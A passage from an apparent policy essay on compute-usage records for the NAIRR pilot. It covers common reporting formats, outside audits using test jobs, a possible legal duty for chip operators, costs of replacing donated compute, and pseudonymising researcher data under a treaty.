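A useful record might show that project 1042 used 64 H100s from 9 a.m. on 3 March to 9 a.m. on 6 March to train model A, at 38% utilisation. An auditor could calculate from this that the team used 4,608 GPU-hours and performed about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Because the record names the model, the auditor could also add up the operations from training stages that a team had run on different clouds.

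The Operations Center has to update its metrics plan about six months into its award, which would be a good time to propose a common format for records. Dahan and colleagues list eight company-run cloud, hardware and model services that were not paused. If each needed six weeks of an engineer's time, the total would be about one person-year. That is a small amount of work, and the records would help NSF even if no treaty came into force. But a common format wouldn't prevent false entries, and the center has no stated power to require companies to use it.

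#### Outside audit

The body that NSF may fund to evaluate NAIRR could also audit usage. A six-person team like METR's might cost $1.8 million a year at $300,000 per person, about a quarter of the Operations Center's annual budget. NAIRR could use fewer people if they checked samples of usage.

Auditors could do one test without seeing a company's logs. They could get NAIRR allocations under ordinary project names, run jobs of known size, and check whether the company reports them. If the company left out 10% of jobs at random, 30 test jobs would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one that it left out.

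Like test jobs on a university machine, this would miss a company that left out only its own secret run. Auditors would need access to the whole data centre to find that run.

#### A duty in law

Congress could require anyone who operates more than a certain number of advanced chips to keep usage records, correct them and admit inspectors. The duty would come from having the chips, as similar duties come from having uranium, so a company could not escape it by leaving NAIRR. It would also cover the company's own training runs.

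S. 4441 does nothing like this. Adding a power to demand the companies' records would help NSF run the programme, but if that power applied only to NAIRR providers, the companies could still avoid it by leaving.

Only the legal duty would fully fill the gap identified in the argument against NAIRR. But it would be by far the hardest to adopt, and imposing it on a whole industry for the sake of a research programme would make little sense. NSF could adopt the format and the reporting clauses now, test audits with willing companies, and leave the wider duty to whoever negotiates a treaty.

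### What donors and researchers might lose

If reporting drove donors away, NAIRR would lose a lot of computing. The GPU-hours that NVIDIA and Voltage Park pledged, plus those that Microsoft's credits could buy, total about 13.5 million. Replacing them at $3 an hour would cost about $40 million, or $20 million a year over the two years planned for the pilot. That is nearly three times the Operations Center's annual budget, but not an impossible sum for the federal government. As a paying customer, NSF would also have more leverage. NSF could not replace OpenAI's or Anthropic's models this way, because nobody else could supply them without the developer's agreement.

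Having to report monthly totals would probably drive few donors away, but having to admit foreign inspectors might drive away more. NSF should therefore keep ordinary reporting separate from treaty inspections so that donors don't have to accept both at once.

Researchers have more to fear from detailed records. Under a treaty, a list of users could reach the government of a country that some students had left for political reasons. A sudden jump in a project's GPU-hours could also alert a competing laboratory to a promising result months before publication.

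Most of this is avoidable. The pilot could give each project and model a code, keep the key to the codes, and send inspectors no personal names. It could also remove job names, since they might mention a disease or an industrial partner. The codes would have to stay the same across all providers, or a team could split one large run between several clouds without anyone noticing.

Codes would not fully protect a project whose size or timing made it easy to recognise from the public award list. For those projects, inspectors could read the detailed records on site and take away only the totals. This would be slower, and the other government would have to trust its inspectors more, but it seems worthwhile to keep a student's name out of a foreign government's files.
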